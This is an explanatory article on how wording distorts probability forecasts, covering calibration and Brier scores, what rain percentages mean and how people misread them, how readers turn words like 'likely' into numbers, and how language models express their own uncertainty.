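# Turning numerical forecasts into prose without distorting uncertainty

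## What a numerical forecast says and how prose can distort it

A numerical forecast attaches a probability to an event, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a patient reacts badly to a drug. Meteorologists, doctors, intelligence analysts and, increasingly, language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) often put these numbers into prose. Readers may then form, and act on, a belief that differs noticeably from the forecast. Psychologists have studied this problem for more than half a century, mostly by asking people what words such as "likely" mean to them. Research on how language models put uncertainty into words dates only from about 2022.

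A change of wording can change a decision even when the probability stays the same. Teigen and Brun (1999), in *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, told participants about Marianne, a migraine patient considering a new and controversial treatment. When participants read that there was "some possibility" of the treatment helping, nearly all would have advised her to try it. When they read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help, only a third would have. In a third group, which got a number instead, 58% were for the treatment and 42% against. Teigen and Brun took both phrases to mean roughly 30–35%, according to Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, so Marianne's chances were supposed to be the same in every group, though some participants may have read a higher number into one phrase than the other. Either way, a doctor who used one of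 those phrases to mean only "about one in three" would have been giving advice without intending to.

### What the number means

A forecast probability is the number, from 0 to 1 or 0% to 100%, that a forecast assigns to a defined event. A 30% chance of rain also means a 70% chance of no rain, so one day's weather can't show whether the forecast was right or wrong. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

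People still judge forecasts by single outcomes. In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture reviewing this research, Teigen (2025) describes two imaginary forecasters. One says it is "possible" that the oil price will reach $20 in October; the other says it is "not quite certain". Two thirds of participants thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Another group was told that the price did reach $20, and two thirds of them said the first forecaster was more right, although that forecaster's more positive phrase suggested a lower probability.

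Testing a forecaster's calibration fairly takes many forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about 30% of the events given a 30% chance should occur. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models, whose answers with a confidence of 0.45 should be correct 45 times out of 100. A forecaster is overconfident if events given a 90% chance happen 70% of the time, and underconfident if events given a 70% chance happen 90% of the time. Scholars still disagree about which of these better describes national security officials, as Friedman (2025) recounts in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*.

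A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful, however. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. A forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing a day for a picnic. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, can distinguish this forecaster from a more informative one. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. After a forecast of 30%, a wet day scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 and a dry day scores 0.3² = 0.09, so this forecaster averages 0.21. A second forecaster who says 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half, and is calibrated on both, averages 0.17.

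### The event, its probability and the evidence behind it

A sentence reporting a forecast must distinguish what might happen, how probable it is, and how sure anyone can be of that probability.

Prose can distort a forecast by leaving the event unclear. "Rain" needs a place and a period, and people misread rain forecasts partly because they aren't sure what the percentage is a percentage of. Forecasts of amounts cause more trouble. In a study from Teigen's 2025 lecture, participants looked at a probability distribution for the cost of a highway, and 79% called a cost in the central band, from 100 to 110 million dollars, "likely", although that band held only 16% of the distribution. Few would use the word for the upper tail, which also held 16%. So "the road will likely cost 100 to 110 million" is natural English for the most typical outcome, but official guidelines would reserve "likely"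 for probabilities of about 60% or more. A writer can avoid this confusion by first specifying the event, as in "a 16% chance that the cost falls between 100 and 110 million".

How firmly a probability is known is separate from how high it is. Suppose two people both put the chance of rain at 30%. One has records of a thousand similar days, of which 300 were wet. The other moved to town last week and is guessing. They differ in second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the probability itself. Charles Sanders Peirce illustrated this in *The Probability of Induction* (1878) with beans drawn from a bag of unknown mixture. If half the beans in a sample are red, the natural estimate for the bag is one half, whether the sample holds two beans or a thousand, but the larger sample supports that estimate better.

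The economist John Maynard Keynes used the word "weight" for the amount of relevant evidence behind a conclusion, as distinct from the conclusion's probability. Peden (2018), in *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"*, defends a simple measure of weight suggested by the philosopher Henry Kyburg. If the evidence narrows the probability only to between x and y, the weight is 1 − (y − x). Evidence that puts the chance of rain between 28% and 32% has a weight of 0.96, while a hunch that puts it between 10% and 60% has a weight of 0.50.

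Confidence in a probability doesn't matter for a single bet placed right now, at least by the textbook rule of maximising expected value. If the right figure is equally likely to be 10% or 50%, the chance of rain is still 30%. But Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, insist on keeping probability and confidence separate, partly because people can often wait before deciding. One more wet day moves the long record from 300 in 1,000 to 301 in 1,001, which is still 30%. If the newcomer's guess deserves about as much trust as ten days of data, the same wet day moves it from 3 in 10 to 4 in 11, or 36%. The newcomer should probably watch the weather for a while before deciding.

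Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate this with two American decisions. In 2007 analysts were virtually certain that a reactor in Syria had a military purpose, but the CIA's director could offer President Bush only "low confidence" that it belonged to a weapons programme. The reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material and there were still ways to learn more, so Bush didn't strike. When President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound at Abbottabad, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team said 95% and the agency's deputy director said 60%. By the spring of 2011 officials had run out of feasible ways to learn more, and Obama ordered a raid, even though analysts were less sure that bin Laden was there than they had been about the reactor's purpose.

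Wording can change how much evidence and expert agreement readers think a forecast has, while leaving the probability they perceive more or less alone. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) gave 481 people in the UK forecasts with either "unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". On average, readers took "unlikely" to mean 24% and "a small possibility" to mean 19%. Yet 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, against 22% for "a small possibility". In a further experiment, "unlikely" also made a temperature forecast seem less well supported by evidence, though the researchers found no clear difference for a rainfall forecast. The way a number is written can also affect what readers infer. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people hear round figures as approximate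 and a figure like 52% as precise, so writing a guess as "31.4%" would mislead readers about its precision.

### From the forecaster's number to the reader's

Somebody turns a forecast probability, p, into text, and a reader turns the text into their own estimate, q. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this chain. A "reader function" takes a question and a text and returns the reader's probabilities for the possible answers; the reader then picks the action with the lowest expected loss. The paper defines a language model as linguistically calibrated if its readers end up with calibrated forecasts. Calibration therefore depends on the audience, and the same clinical note might lead doctors, but not patients, to calibrated forecasts.

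The cost of a gap between p and q is easy to work out. Suppose p is right and a reader relies on q. The event happens with probability p, and the reader then scores (1 − q)²; otherwise the reader scores q². The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event, and no amount of good writing will reduce it. The second is the price of the distortion, and it vanishes only when q equals p. (The same algebra explains why forecasters have no reason to shade their numbers under this score: anyone who believes p does best, on average, by saying p.)

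With many readers, the second term averages out to two parts:

average of (q − p)² = (average q − p)² + variance of q

The first part is squared bias, the square of the difference between readers' average interpretation and the forecast. The second is the spread among their interpretations. For example, a forecaster with p = 0.30 for rain might write "rain is possible", and three readers might take this to mean 30%, 50% and 70%.

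| Reader's estimate q | Added loss (q − p)² | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Average: 0.50 | 0.067 | 0.277 |

The average estimate is 0.50, so the squared bias is 0.20² = 0.04. The variance is 0.027. Together they add 0.067 to the unavoidable 0.21, giving the three readers an average expected score of 0.277. Someone who had heard no forecast and said "fifty-fifty" would expect a better score, 0.25, even though the three had read a sentence based on a correct forecast. The readers are invented but plausible. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, interpretations of "possible" range from 17% to 89%.

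When readers take a word to mean a higher probability than intended, a writer can correct that bias by choosing a lower word, but the spread remains if readers disagree about the new word too. Numbers help with both problems. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) had 1,202 people read an imaginary analyst's forecast about the fate of 1,000 displaced civilians. Some saw a word such as "likely", some a range such as 60–90%, and some both. Estimates were closer to the intended meaning with the range than with the word alone, even though everyone had first seen a table of the prescribed words, in most cases with the numbers beside them. Adding the word to the range did not improve the estimates further.

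How much a distorted forecast matters depends on the decision. Suppose the organiser of an outdoor concert can hire a stage cover for $400 and will lose $1,000 of equipment if it rains on a bare stage. Hiring pays if the chance of rain is above 400/1,000, or 40%. At p = 0.30 the expected loss without a cover is $300, so the organiser should not hire one. If the wording leads the organiser to estimate 35%, the decision stays the same and the distortion is harmless. At 50% the organiser hires the cover, spending $400 to avoid an expected loss of $300, and is $100 worse off. At 70% the organiser is still $100 worse off, although the added Brier loss is four times as large. A smaller error can also change the decision. If the forecast were 38% and the organiser's estimate 42%, the organiser would wrongly hire the cover, at an expected cost of only $20. Someone writing for the public can't know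 each reader's threshold, which is a good reason to keep every reader's estimate q close to p.

### A supplied forecast and a model's own confidence

When a language model writes the sentence, it may only communicate a p that another method has estimated, or it may have to estimate p and communicate it at the same time. Ulmer and colleagues distinguish between these two cases.

In the first case, a weather service supplies "30%" and the model puts it into words. The model doesn't have to estimate the probability itself. What readers understood can be checked against the supplied number, and if the two differ, either the wording was faulty or the readers misread it.

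In the second case, someone asks the model for the date of a battle, and it adds "I'm fairly sure". The event in question is now "this answer is correct", and nobody has supplied a probability for it. Researchers can compare the model's stated confidence with how often it is right, or with its internal confidence, which they measure from its output probabilities, its internal activations or the agreement among its repeated answers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) lists "faithful uncertainty" among the terms for a match between how decisive a model sounds and how uncertain it is internally. If a model gives the same date nine times out of ten and calls it "very likely", its wording matches its internal confidence, but the date may still be wrong. Sometimes a model hardly hedges at all. When the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles in March 2025, ChatGPT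 was wrong 67% of the time and, by Ulmer and colleagues' account, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

Once a model's confidence has been measured as a number, putting it into words is much like relaying a forecast. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that takes this measurement and then picks a matching hedge from a table based on studies of how people understand such phrases. Problems can arise when the model's own view affects how it conveys someone else's number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models translated probability words into numbers much as people do, except that the models' prior beliefs about the statement distorted the result. Preference training, which uses judgements of which of two answers is better, may also affect how sure a model sounds.

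Hedging a probability can obscure what is uncertain. In "I think there may be a 30% chance of rain", the words "I think" and "may" could express doubt about the rain, the quality of the forecast, or the model's recall of the figure. "The weather service puts the chance of rain in Oslo tomorrow at 30%" attributes the forecast to its source. Any doubt about whether the model has the latest figure can go in a separate sentence.

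## Saying what the probability refers to: the case of rain forecasts

"A 30% chance of rain in Oslo tomorrow" doesn't specify how much water counts as rain, whether a shower on the other side of the city counts, or whether "tomorrow" includes the evening. Two people can remember the figure correctly and expect different weather. Suppose one of them thinks it means that rain will fall for 30% of the day, and so is certain of getting some rain. If the chance is 30%, being certain adds (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 to the expected Brier score, while misreading the number as 90% would add (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36.

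### The official definition and two ways to reach 30%

According to the National Weather Service's *Anatomy of a Forecast*, the probability of precipitation in an American forecast is the chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain (about a quarter of a millimetre), or snow that melts to that amount, will fall at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. The period is normally 12 hours, so "today" runs from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., and the area is usually a county. "Any given point" means one particular spot, such as somebody's garden, though people might understandably read it as "anywhere in the county".

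Forecasters often explain the figure with a formula, which WDRB, a television station in Louisville, Kentucky, has given its audience:

probability of precipitation = C × A

C is the forecaster's confidence that rain will fall somewhere in the area, and A is the share of the area that will get measurable rain if any falls. Suppose summer showers are certain to form over a county but will wet only 30% of it. The probability is 100% × 30% = 30%. Now suppose a band of rain has an even chance of missing the county, but would wet 60% of it if it arrived. The probability is 50% × 60%, which is 30% again. The multiplication works because a garden gets wet only if rain reaches the county and then also falls on that garden. (If some gardens are on rainy hillsides and others aren't, the formula gives the average chance across the county.)

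The difference between these two days matters to a road crew responsible for the whole county, but not to someone walking the dog. The crew is certain to have wet roads somewhere on the day of showers, but has only a 50% chance of them on the day the rain band might miss. The published figure is 30% for both days, and it isn't the chance of rain somewhere in the county on either day.

The formula also shows why it is easy to misread a 30% chance of rain as "it will rain in 30% of the area." That statement is true on the day of showers. On the other day, rain covers either 60% of the county or none of it, so the coverage averages 30% but is never actually 30%.

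Meteorologists don't all agree on how to produce the number. *Through the Eyes of the Experts* (2014) reports a survey of more than 155 meteorologists and broadcasters, who were very confident in their definitions of the probability of precipitation but gave different ones. 43% saw little or no consistency in how their field defined it, and only 8% thought the field used it consistently. Some differences came from applying a figure for one point to a wider area, and others from dividing a 12-hour figure into shorter periods. Dividing the period can change the number a lot. If there is a 30% chance of a single one-hour shower, equally likely in any of 12 hours, the chance for each hour is only 2.5%.

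Forecasters can also get a probability from an ensemble, a set of computer simulations that start from slightly different conditions. If 15 of 50 simulations put rain on a particular garden, the chance of rain there is 30%, and nobody has to estimate C and A separately. But 25 of the 50 might have rain somewhere in the county, a 50% chance, so the forecaster still has to specify which event the percentage describes. The area factor matters less when the area is small. In *Interpreting adjectives in weather forecasting*, an online forum discussion, a contributor who appears to work for the weather service describes forecasts for grid squares 1.25 or 2.5 km across. Rain that reaches a square that small will usually wet most of it.

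### What people think the percentage means

American forecasts have included rain percentages since 1965, but by the late 1970s some meteorologists wanted to drop them because they thought the public didn't understand them. In *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) pointed out that people might be misunderstanding either the probability or the event it referred to, and that earlier studies hadn't separated the two. They gave a questionnaire to 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them students.

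Participants understood the probability better than the event it referred to. When asked what an 80% forecast meant, 90% chose the right answer, and they did about as well when that answer was worded as a 20% chance of no precipitation. But only 39% took a 30% forecast to mean a 30% chance at one particular point, while 56% thought it was the chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area. When the forecast was "precipitation is likely today", 28% chose the point and 44% chose somewhere in the area. The difference between 39% and 28% could be due to chance, but there was no sign that removing percentages would clear up the confusion. The sample was small and unrepresentative, however, and in pre-tests with 236 people in other American towns, 51% chose the point.

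In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in public places in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. Participants could answer that it would rain tomorrow for 30% of the time, that it would rain tomorrow in 30% of the region, or that it would rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. The researchers counted the "days" answer as correct. About two thirds of New Yorkers chose it, but only between a fifth and a third of people did in the European cities. There, "time" was the most popular answer and "days" was most often rejected as the worst. One person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd". Some people gave other interpretations, such as that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, and a woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black.

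Familiarity with the forecasts explained only a little of this. Dutch forecasters had used rain percentages since 1975, while the Greek mass media didn't report them, yet only a minority chose "days" in both Amsterdam and Athens. People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were slightly more likely to choose "days" (a correlation of 0.2).

Official explanations sometimes added to the confusion. Gigerenzer and colleagues found a page from the Dutch weather institute that matched a 30–70% chance with both "possible" and "in some places", as if the percentage measured certainty and area at once.

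### The reference-class problem

Gigerenzer and colleagues blame these misreadings on the failure to specify a reference class, the set of cases a percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

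On this view, Murphy and colleagues' "correct" answer is incomplete, because people who hear that there is a 30% chance of rain at one point still don't know what the three cases in ten are. The complaint is fair, but defining the event is a separate task from defining the class of cases, and it would already remove the worst mistakes.

A rain gauge in the garden either catches 0.01 inch between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. or it doesn't, so a 30% chance of that event does not mean rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the region.

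"Days like tomorrow" also has a problem, because tomorrow resembles other days in many ways. Suppose it rains on 45% of a town's November days, but on only 20% of November days with high pressure. If tomorrow is a November day with high pressure, it belongs to both groups, and the phrase doesn't specify which one to count. Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig (2020), in *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, used the clearer wording that it will rain on 30% of the days for which forecasters issue this forecast. This is what calibration requires, so the statement is true only if the forecaster is well calibrated, which anyone with the records can check.

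The clearer wording didn't produce better results. In a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany, 23% chose the correct interpretation, while 47% thought a 30% chance of rain meant that rain would fall in 30% of the area. Among 144 experts at the German weather service, 77% answered correctly, but 21% chose the interpretation about area.

### Attempts to improve understanding

Susan Joslyn and colleagues at the University of Washington tested ways to prevent misreadings of rain forecasts in 2009, in three experiments with more than 450 students. In the first experiment, each student saw a rain percentage with a cloud icon, a pie chart or a bar graph. The students then had to estimate how much of the time it would rain and over how much of the region. The correct answer to both questions was that the forecast didn't include this information, and only 43% of the students answered both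 correctly. Open-ended questions in the second experiment produced a similar result.

In the third experiment, some students saw the usual forecast, others saw it with a pie chart, and others also read the chance of no rain. Overall, 52% answered both questions correctly, and those who read the chance of no rain were significantly less likely to make a mistake. A sentence such as "there is an 80% chance that it will stay dry" is hard to reconcile with the idea that rain is certain and only its timing or location is uncertain.

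Juanchich and Sirota (2018), in *Not as gloomy as we thought*, suspected that the tests were partly to blame. The 92 Americans they asked to rate the possible answers found "days like tomorrow" the hardest to understand and imagine, and about a third called it absolutely incomprehensible. The researchers replaced it with a statement that rain would fall "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". Of 114 people, 59% chose the new answer. Excluding those who wrote their own answer, 67% chose it, compared with 53% for "days like tomorrow" in an earlier survey.

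That improvement may be smaller than it looks. In a pilot study, 29% of participants made the common mistake of thinking the new wording referred to a percentage of forecasters. The main study didn't list that mistake as a separate answer, so some people who made it could have chosen the answer counted as correct. The responses to a second question were more encouraging, with 73% recognising that it might not rain at all.

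### The answers that researchers counted as correct

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies tested different parts of the definition.

| Study | Participants | Answer counted as correct | Share choosing it | Place specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 79 in Eugene | 30% chance at one particular point | 39% | One point |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues | 103 in New York | Rain on 30% of days like tomorrow | About two thirds | None |
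| University of Washington, third experiment | Students | Can't tell how long or over what area | 52% | None |
| Juanchich and Sirota | 114 Americans | Rain in 30% of tomorrow's forecasts | 59% | None |
| Fleischhut and colleagues | 1,004 in Germany | Rain on 30% of days with this forecast | 23% | None |

Only Murphy and colleagues, in their test in Eugene, required people to distinguish rain at a point from rain somewhere in the area. A New Yorker who believed that it would rain somewhere in the city on three days out of ten could have chosen "days" and been marked correct, but would have failed the Eugene test.

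Researchers disagree about where in the forecast area the rain must fall. Juanchich and Sirota describe the probability as mainly the share of simulations with rain anywhere in the area. *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*, a review of 327 studies by Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020), likewise gives the generally accepted meaning as rain "somewhere in the forecast area" on a given percentage of days. Murphy and colleagues marked that answer wrong, and it conflicts with the National Weather Service's definition. The Live Science article *Rainy Weather Forecasts Misunderstood by Many* made the same mistake when it explained a 20% chance of rain as an 80% chance of no rain anywhere in the area. Under the National Weather Service's definition, the forecast is also 20% when scattered showers are certain to wet a fifth of the area, even though the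 chance of no rain anywhere is then zero.

### Making good decisions without knowing the definition

People may not need to know what the probability refers to in order to use a forecast well. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked participants how high the chance of rain would have to be for them to take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 55.9% for those who thought the probability referred to days, 53.5% for time and 50.6% for region. These differences are small given how differently the groups interpreted the forecast.

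These mistakes might do little harm to someone planning a short errand, because both lead to about the right odds. If rain will fall on 30% of the region, a shop picked at random has a 30% chance of being in the wet part. If rain will fall for 30% of the day, someone who goes out briefly has a roughly similar chance of getting rained on. But the mistakes would mislead a couple planning an all-day outdoor wedding, who might book a tent because they think some rain is certain. They may do some harm in everyday choices too, since the Washington students who misunderstood the forecast were more likely to say they would carry an umbrella or wear a hooded jacket.

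Experiments mostly find that people make better decisions when they are told how uncertain a forecast is. In *Communicating Probability Forecasts*, a review for the Met Office, Britain's weather service, Mylne (2023) describes two such experiments by Mark Roulston and colleagues. In one, participants played a road manager deciding whether to pay for salt before a possible frost. Those who saw the uncertainty of each temperature forecast made more money than those who saw only the temperature and knew the typical error. Adding the probability of freezing did not improve results further, although participants could have combined it with the costs they had been given to work out the best choice. In the other experiment, by Roulston and Todd Kaplan, participants picked the most probable outcome 85.2% of the time with uncertainty information and 68.5% without it.

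Those participants were university students making decisions about temperature. *The Met Office Weather Game* (Stephens, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2019) tested rain forecasts on a much wider public. More than 8,000 people played an ice-cream seller choosing when and where to sell. Players who saw the probability of rain scored better on average than those who didn't, and players who saw only a weather symbol overestimated the chance of rain. A specific percentage also worked better than a rating of high, medium or low.

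Ripberger and colleagues found the same pattern in nearly all the studies they reviewed that compared forecasts with and without probabilities. They published a journal version of their review, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts*, in 2022. In February 2026 the Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts* announced a review of 25 years of research, which concluded that public understanding shouldn't be a barrier to using probabilities. One of its suggested displays is a symbol showing a 70% chance of rain beside a 30% chance of dry weather, much like the wording that helped Joslyn's students.

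This is good evidence for publishing percentages, but weaker evidence that the definition doesn't matter. An ice-cream seller in a game knows which place and time the forecast is for, but a person reading "30% chance of rain" on a phone may not.

A forecast without a number is still uncertain, and people can underestimate how uncertain it is. Fleischhut and colleagues asked Germans how many of ten next-day thunderstorm forecasts for their area would turn out to be false alarms. The typical guess was four, and the true figure was about eight.

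### Weather words and wet bias

The National Weather Service also prescribes words for its percentages, along with terms for the area that showers will cover.

| Probability of precipitation | Word | Area term, for showers and thunderstorms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | Isolated, few |
| 20% | Slight chance | Widely scattered |
| 30–50% | Chance | Scattered |
| 60–70% | Likely | Numerous, or none |
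| 80–100% | None | None |

Someone who hears only "a chance of rain" can't tell whether the probability is 30% or 50%. At 80%, the forecast becomes a plain statement such as "rain", which omits the one-in-five chance of a dry day. A report from the US National Academies criticised "slight chance", "chance" and "likely" as vague because people take them to cover a wide range of probabilities.

The area term "scattered showers" implies that showers will definitely form somewhere. That suits a day when C is close to 100%, but not a day when a rain band has an even chance of missing the county. A person or language model given only the 30% figure can't tell which kind of day it is, and so shouldn't write "scattered".

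Some broadcasters change the number itself. A forecaster writing for WDRB considers a day when rain is certain to cover 30% of the viewing area. If the rain would be heavy and last all day, the forecaster would raise the figure to "probably 60%" and note which part of the area it applied to. One number then stands for probability, amount and duration, so the concert organiser with the 40% threshold might hire a stage cover unnecessarily. "A 30% chance of rain, but heavy and lasting all day where it falls" would give the same warning without changing the probability.

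Other broadcasters overstate low chances of rain, a habit known as wet bias. One explanation is that viewers resent getting wet after a dry forecast more than carrying an umbrella they didn't need.

People who hate getting wet can already protect themselves by taking an umbrella when the chance of rain is only 10%. If a broadcaster also raises the number to be safe, those people end up more cautious than they intended. Suppose a house painter can postpone a job for $100 or risk losing $1,000 of work to rain. Postponing makes sense when the chance of rain is above 10%. If the real chance is 5%, the expected loss from going ahead is only $50, but a forecast of 20% would persuade the painter to spend $100 to avoid it.

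### A clearer forecast

Gigerenzer and colleagues suggest adding that the percentage doesn't refer to how long, where or how much it will rain, and that "at least a trace" of rain follows three out of ten such forecasts. "Trace" is a poor choice because to a meteorologist it means an amount too small to measure, which falls below the official threshold. Their wording also leaves out the place. Longer explanations may not help everyone, since Juanchich and Sirota note that earlier attempts to clarify the forecast brought slight improvements at best. Including the chance of no rain has some experimental support and takes only a few words, so it is worth doing.

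For a reader in Eugene, "30% chance of rain tomorrow" could become:

> Between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. tomorrow, your street in Eugene has a 30% chance of getting at least 0.01 inch of rain, and a 70% chance of getting less than that or none.

If the forecaster knows that showers will form but be patchy, he or she can add, "Showers are almost certain somewhere in the county." If the doubt is about whether the rain will arrive at all, the forecaster can instead add, "There is an even chance that the rain will miss the county completely."

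## How readers turn probability words back into numbers

A forecast that gives the exact place, period and amount of rain can still mislead readers if it states the probability in words. If the forecast for the street in Eugene said rain was "unlikely", some readers would take that to mean 5% and others 30%.

### Measuring what a word means

The quickest way to find out what "likely" means to people is to ask them for a number. In *CAPphrase*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski used an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Single numbers don't show the range of probabilities a person would accept for a phrase. They are also rough, and Kucharski notes in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that more than half of the answers were multiples of 10.

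Asking readers for a range captures some of the vagueness of a probability word. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) asked people for their lowest, highest and best estimates of what the writers of intelligence reports meant by words such as "likely". Somebody might answer that "likely" means anything from 55% to 90%, with 70% as the best guess. Taken literally, that range makes "likely" correct for a 55% chance and wrong for a 54% chance, but few people would draw the line so sharply.

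A membership function treats a word as applying to probabilities by degrees, without a sharp cutoff. It gives each probability a score from 0 to 1 for how well the word describes it, where 0 means not at all and 1 means completely. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, found a way to measure these functions without using numbers. They showed participants spinners with a yellow and a red sector, and the size of the yellow sector represented a probability. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, used the same method with 20 graduate students. Each student saw a phrase above two spinners and moved an arrow towards the spinner that the phrase described better, moving it further if the difference was large.

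The arrow's position, R, runs from 0 at one spinner to 1 at the other. The spinner at 1 scores 2R − 1 and the other scores 1 − 2R, so both score zero if the arrow stays in the middle. Suppose someone judges "likely" by comparing spinners of 50%, 70% and 90% in pairs. With the first spinner of each pair at 1, they move the arrow to 0.9 for 70% against 50%, 0.6 for 70% against 90%, and 0.8 for 90% against 50%.

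| Spinner | Scores from its two comparisons | Average | Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.8, −0.6 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | −0.2, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |

For this person, 70% is the best example of "likely" among the three, and 90% is a fairly good one.

Comparing every pair of spinners takes a long time, so Wintle and colleagues used a shortcut based on *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017). They drew a straight line from 0 at a person's lowest estimate up to 1 at the best estimate, and another back down to 0 at the highest. If someone's estimates for "likely" range from 55% to 90%, with a best estimate of 70%, a probability of 80% scores (90 − 80)/(90 − 70) = 0.5.

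Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, compared several methods, including asking for a number and asking for a range, and got very similar results. But the method affects how vague a word appears. When Rapoport and colleagues had students rate one spinner at a time, the phrases were vaguer than in paired comparisons in 52 of 100 cases and less vague in 11.

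### Typical readings

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) gathered the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies of students, doctors, other medical workers and science writers. Most of the averages varied only modestly between studies. "Always" averaged 98%, "certain" 95%, and "never" and "impossible" both 1%.

Mosteller and Youtz also found that adding "very" roughly halves a phrase's distance from the end of the scale. The same rule works for "highly" in Kucharski's data, using averages Thimons (2026) calculated in *Tidy Tuesday*. "Likely" averaged 72.6%, 27.4 points below 100%. Halving that distance gives 86.3%, and "highly likely" actually averaged 85.3%. For "highly unlikely", the rule gives 9.5%, and the actual average was 9.2%.

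Individual readers are much harder to predict, as Thimons's figures for some of the phrases show.

| Phrase | Median reading | Range of the middle 80% of readings | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% | 6.0 |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% | 11.3 |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% | 17.7 |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% | 3.7 |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% | 20.5 |
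| Likely | 75% | 60–85% | 10.3 |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% | 5.8 |

Even when the average reading matches the forecast, this spread adds about 0.011 (0.103²) to readers' expected Brier score for "likely" and about 0.042 (0.205²), roughly four times as much, for "realistic possibility". The true increases could be larger, since most of the participants were native English speakers who had chosen to take a quiz about probability.

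Mosteller and Youtz made an exception for "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people. Some readers may take it to mean only that an event can't be ruled out, and others that it has a fair chance. If half of them think of 10% and half of 50%, a chart of their answers has two peaks, and the average of 30% matches neither group's answer. Rapoport and colleagues found a similar split when they tested "possible" on probabilities from 32% to 77%. They measured each student's membership function in two ways, and of the 40 resulting functions, 22 rose to a peak and then fell, six kept rising, and three kept falling.

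### Differences between readers

People who disagree with one another about a word are each fairly consistent over time. When the students in Rapoport and colleagues' study repeated the paired comparisons, usually a day or two later, the correlation between their old and new scores averaged 0.86. One lasting difference was whether "likely" and "probable" have an upper limit. Of the 40 functions for these two words, 17 kept rising up to 95%, the highest probability tested, while 20 peaked and then fell. Some readers would accept "likely" for something almost certain, while others would expect a stronger word.

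A writer choosing one word for a large audience needs some kind of average of readers' membership functions, so Rapoport and colleagues seem too strict in calling such averaging "meaningless". But averaging can hide why readers disagree. If one reader uses "likely" only for 60–70% and another only for 80–90%, the averaged curve makes the word look vague, even though both readers use it precisely.

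Knowing readers' nationality, age or profession doesn't help much in predicting how they will interpret a probability word. Kucharski found that Americans' estimates were only 1.03 times as high as Britons', and that those of people aged 55 to 64 were 0.97 times as high as those of people aged 35 to 44. In Kong, Barnett and Mosteller's *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, doctors, medical students and other professionals gave almost the same median values for 12 expressions. Adjusting the wording for nationality or profession might correct an error of a few percentage points, but two people with the same background can easily differ by 20.

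### Base rates and severity

The same person may also read a word differently depending on the event, partly because of the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen. "Rain is likely" could reasonably suggest a higher number in a wet November than in a desert. Readers' other beliefs matter too. *Never Say "Not"* (Smithson, Budescu and colleagues, 2011) recounts that people convinced about climate change tended to give higher numbers for the probability words in a climate report.

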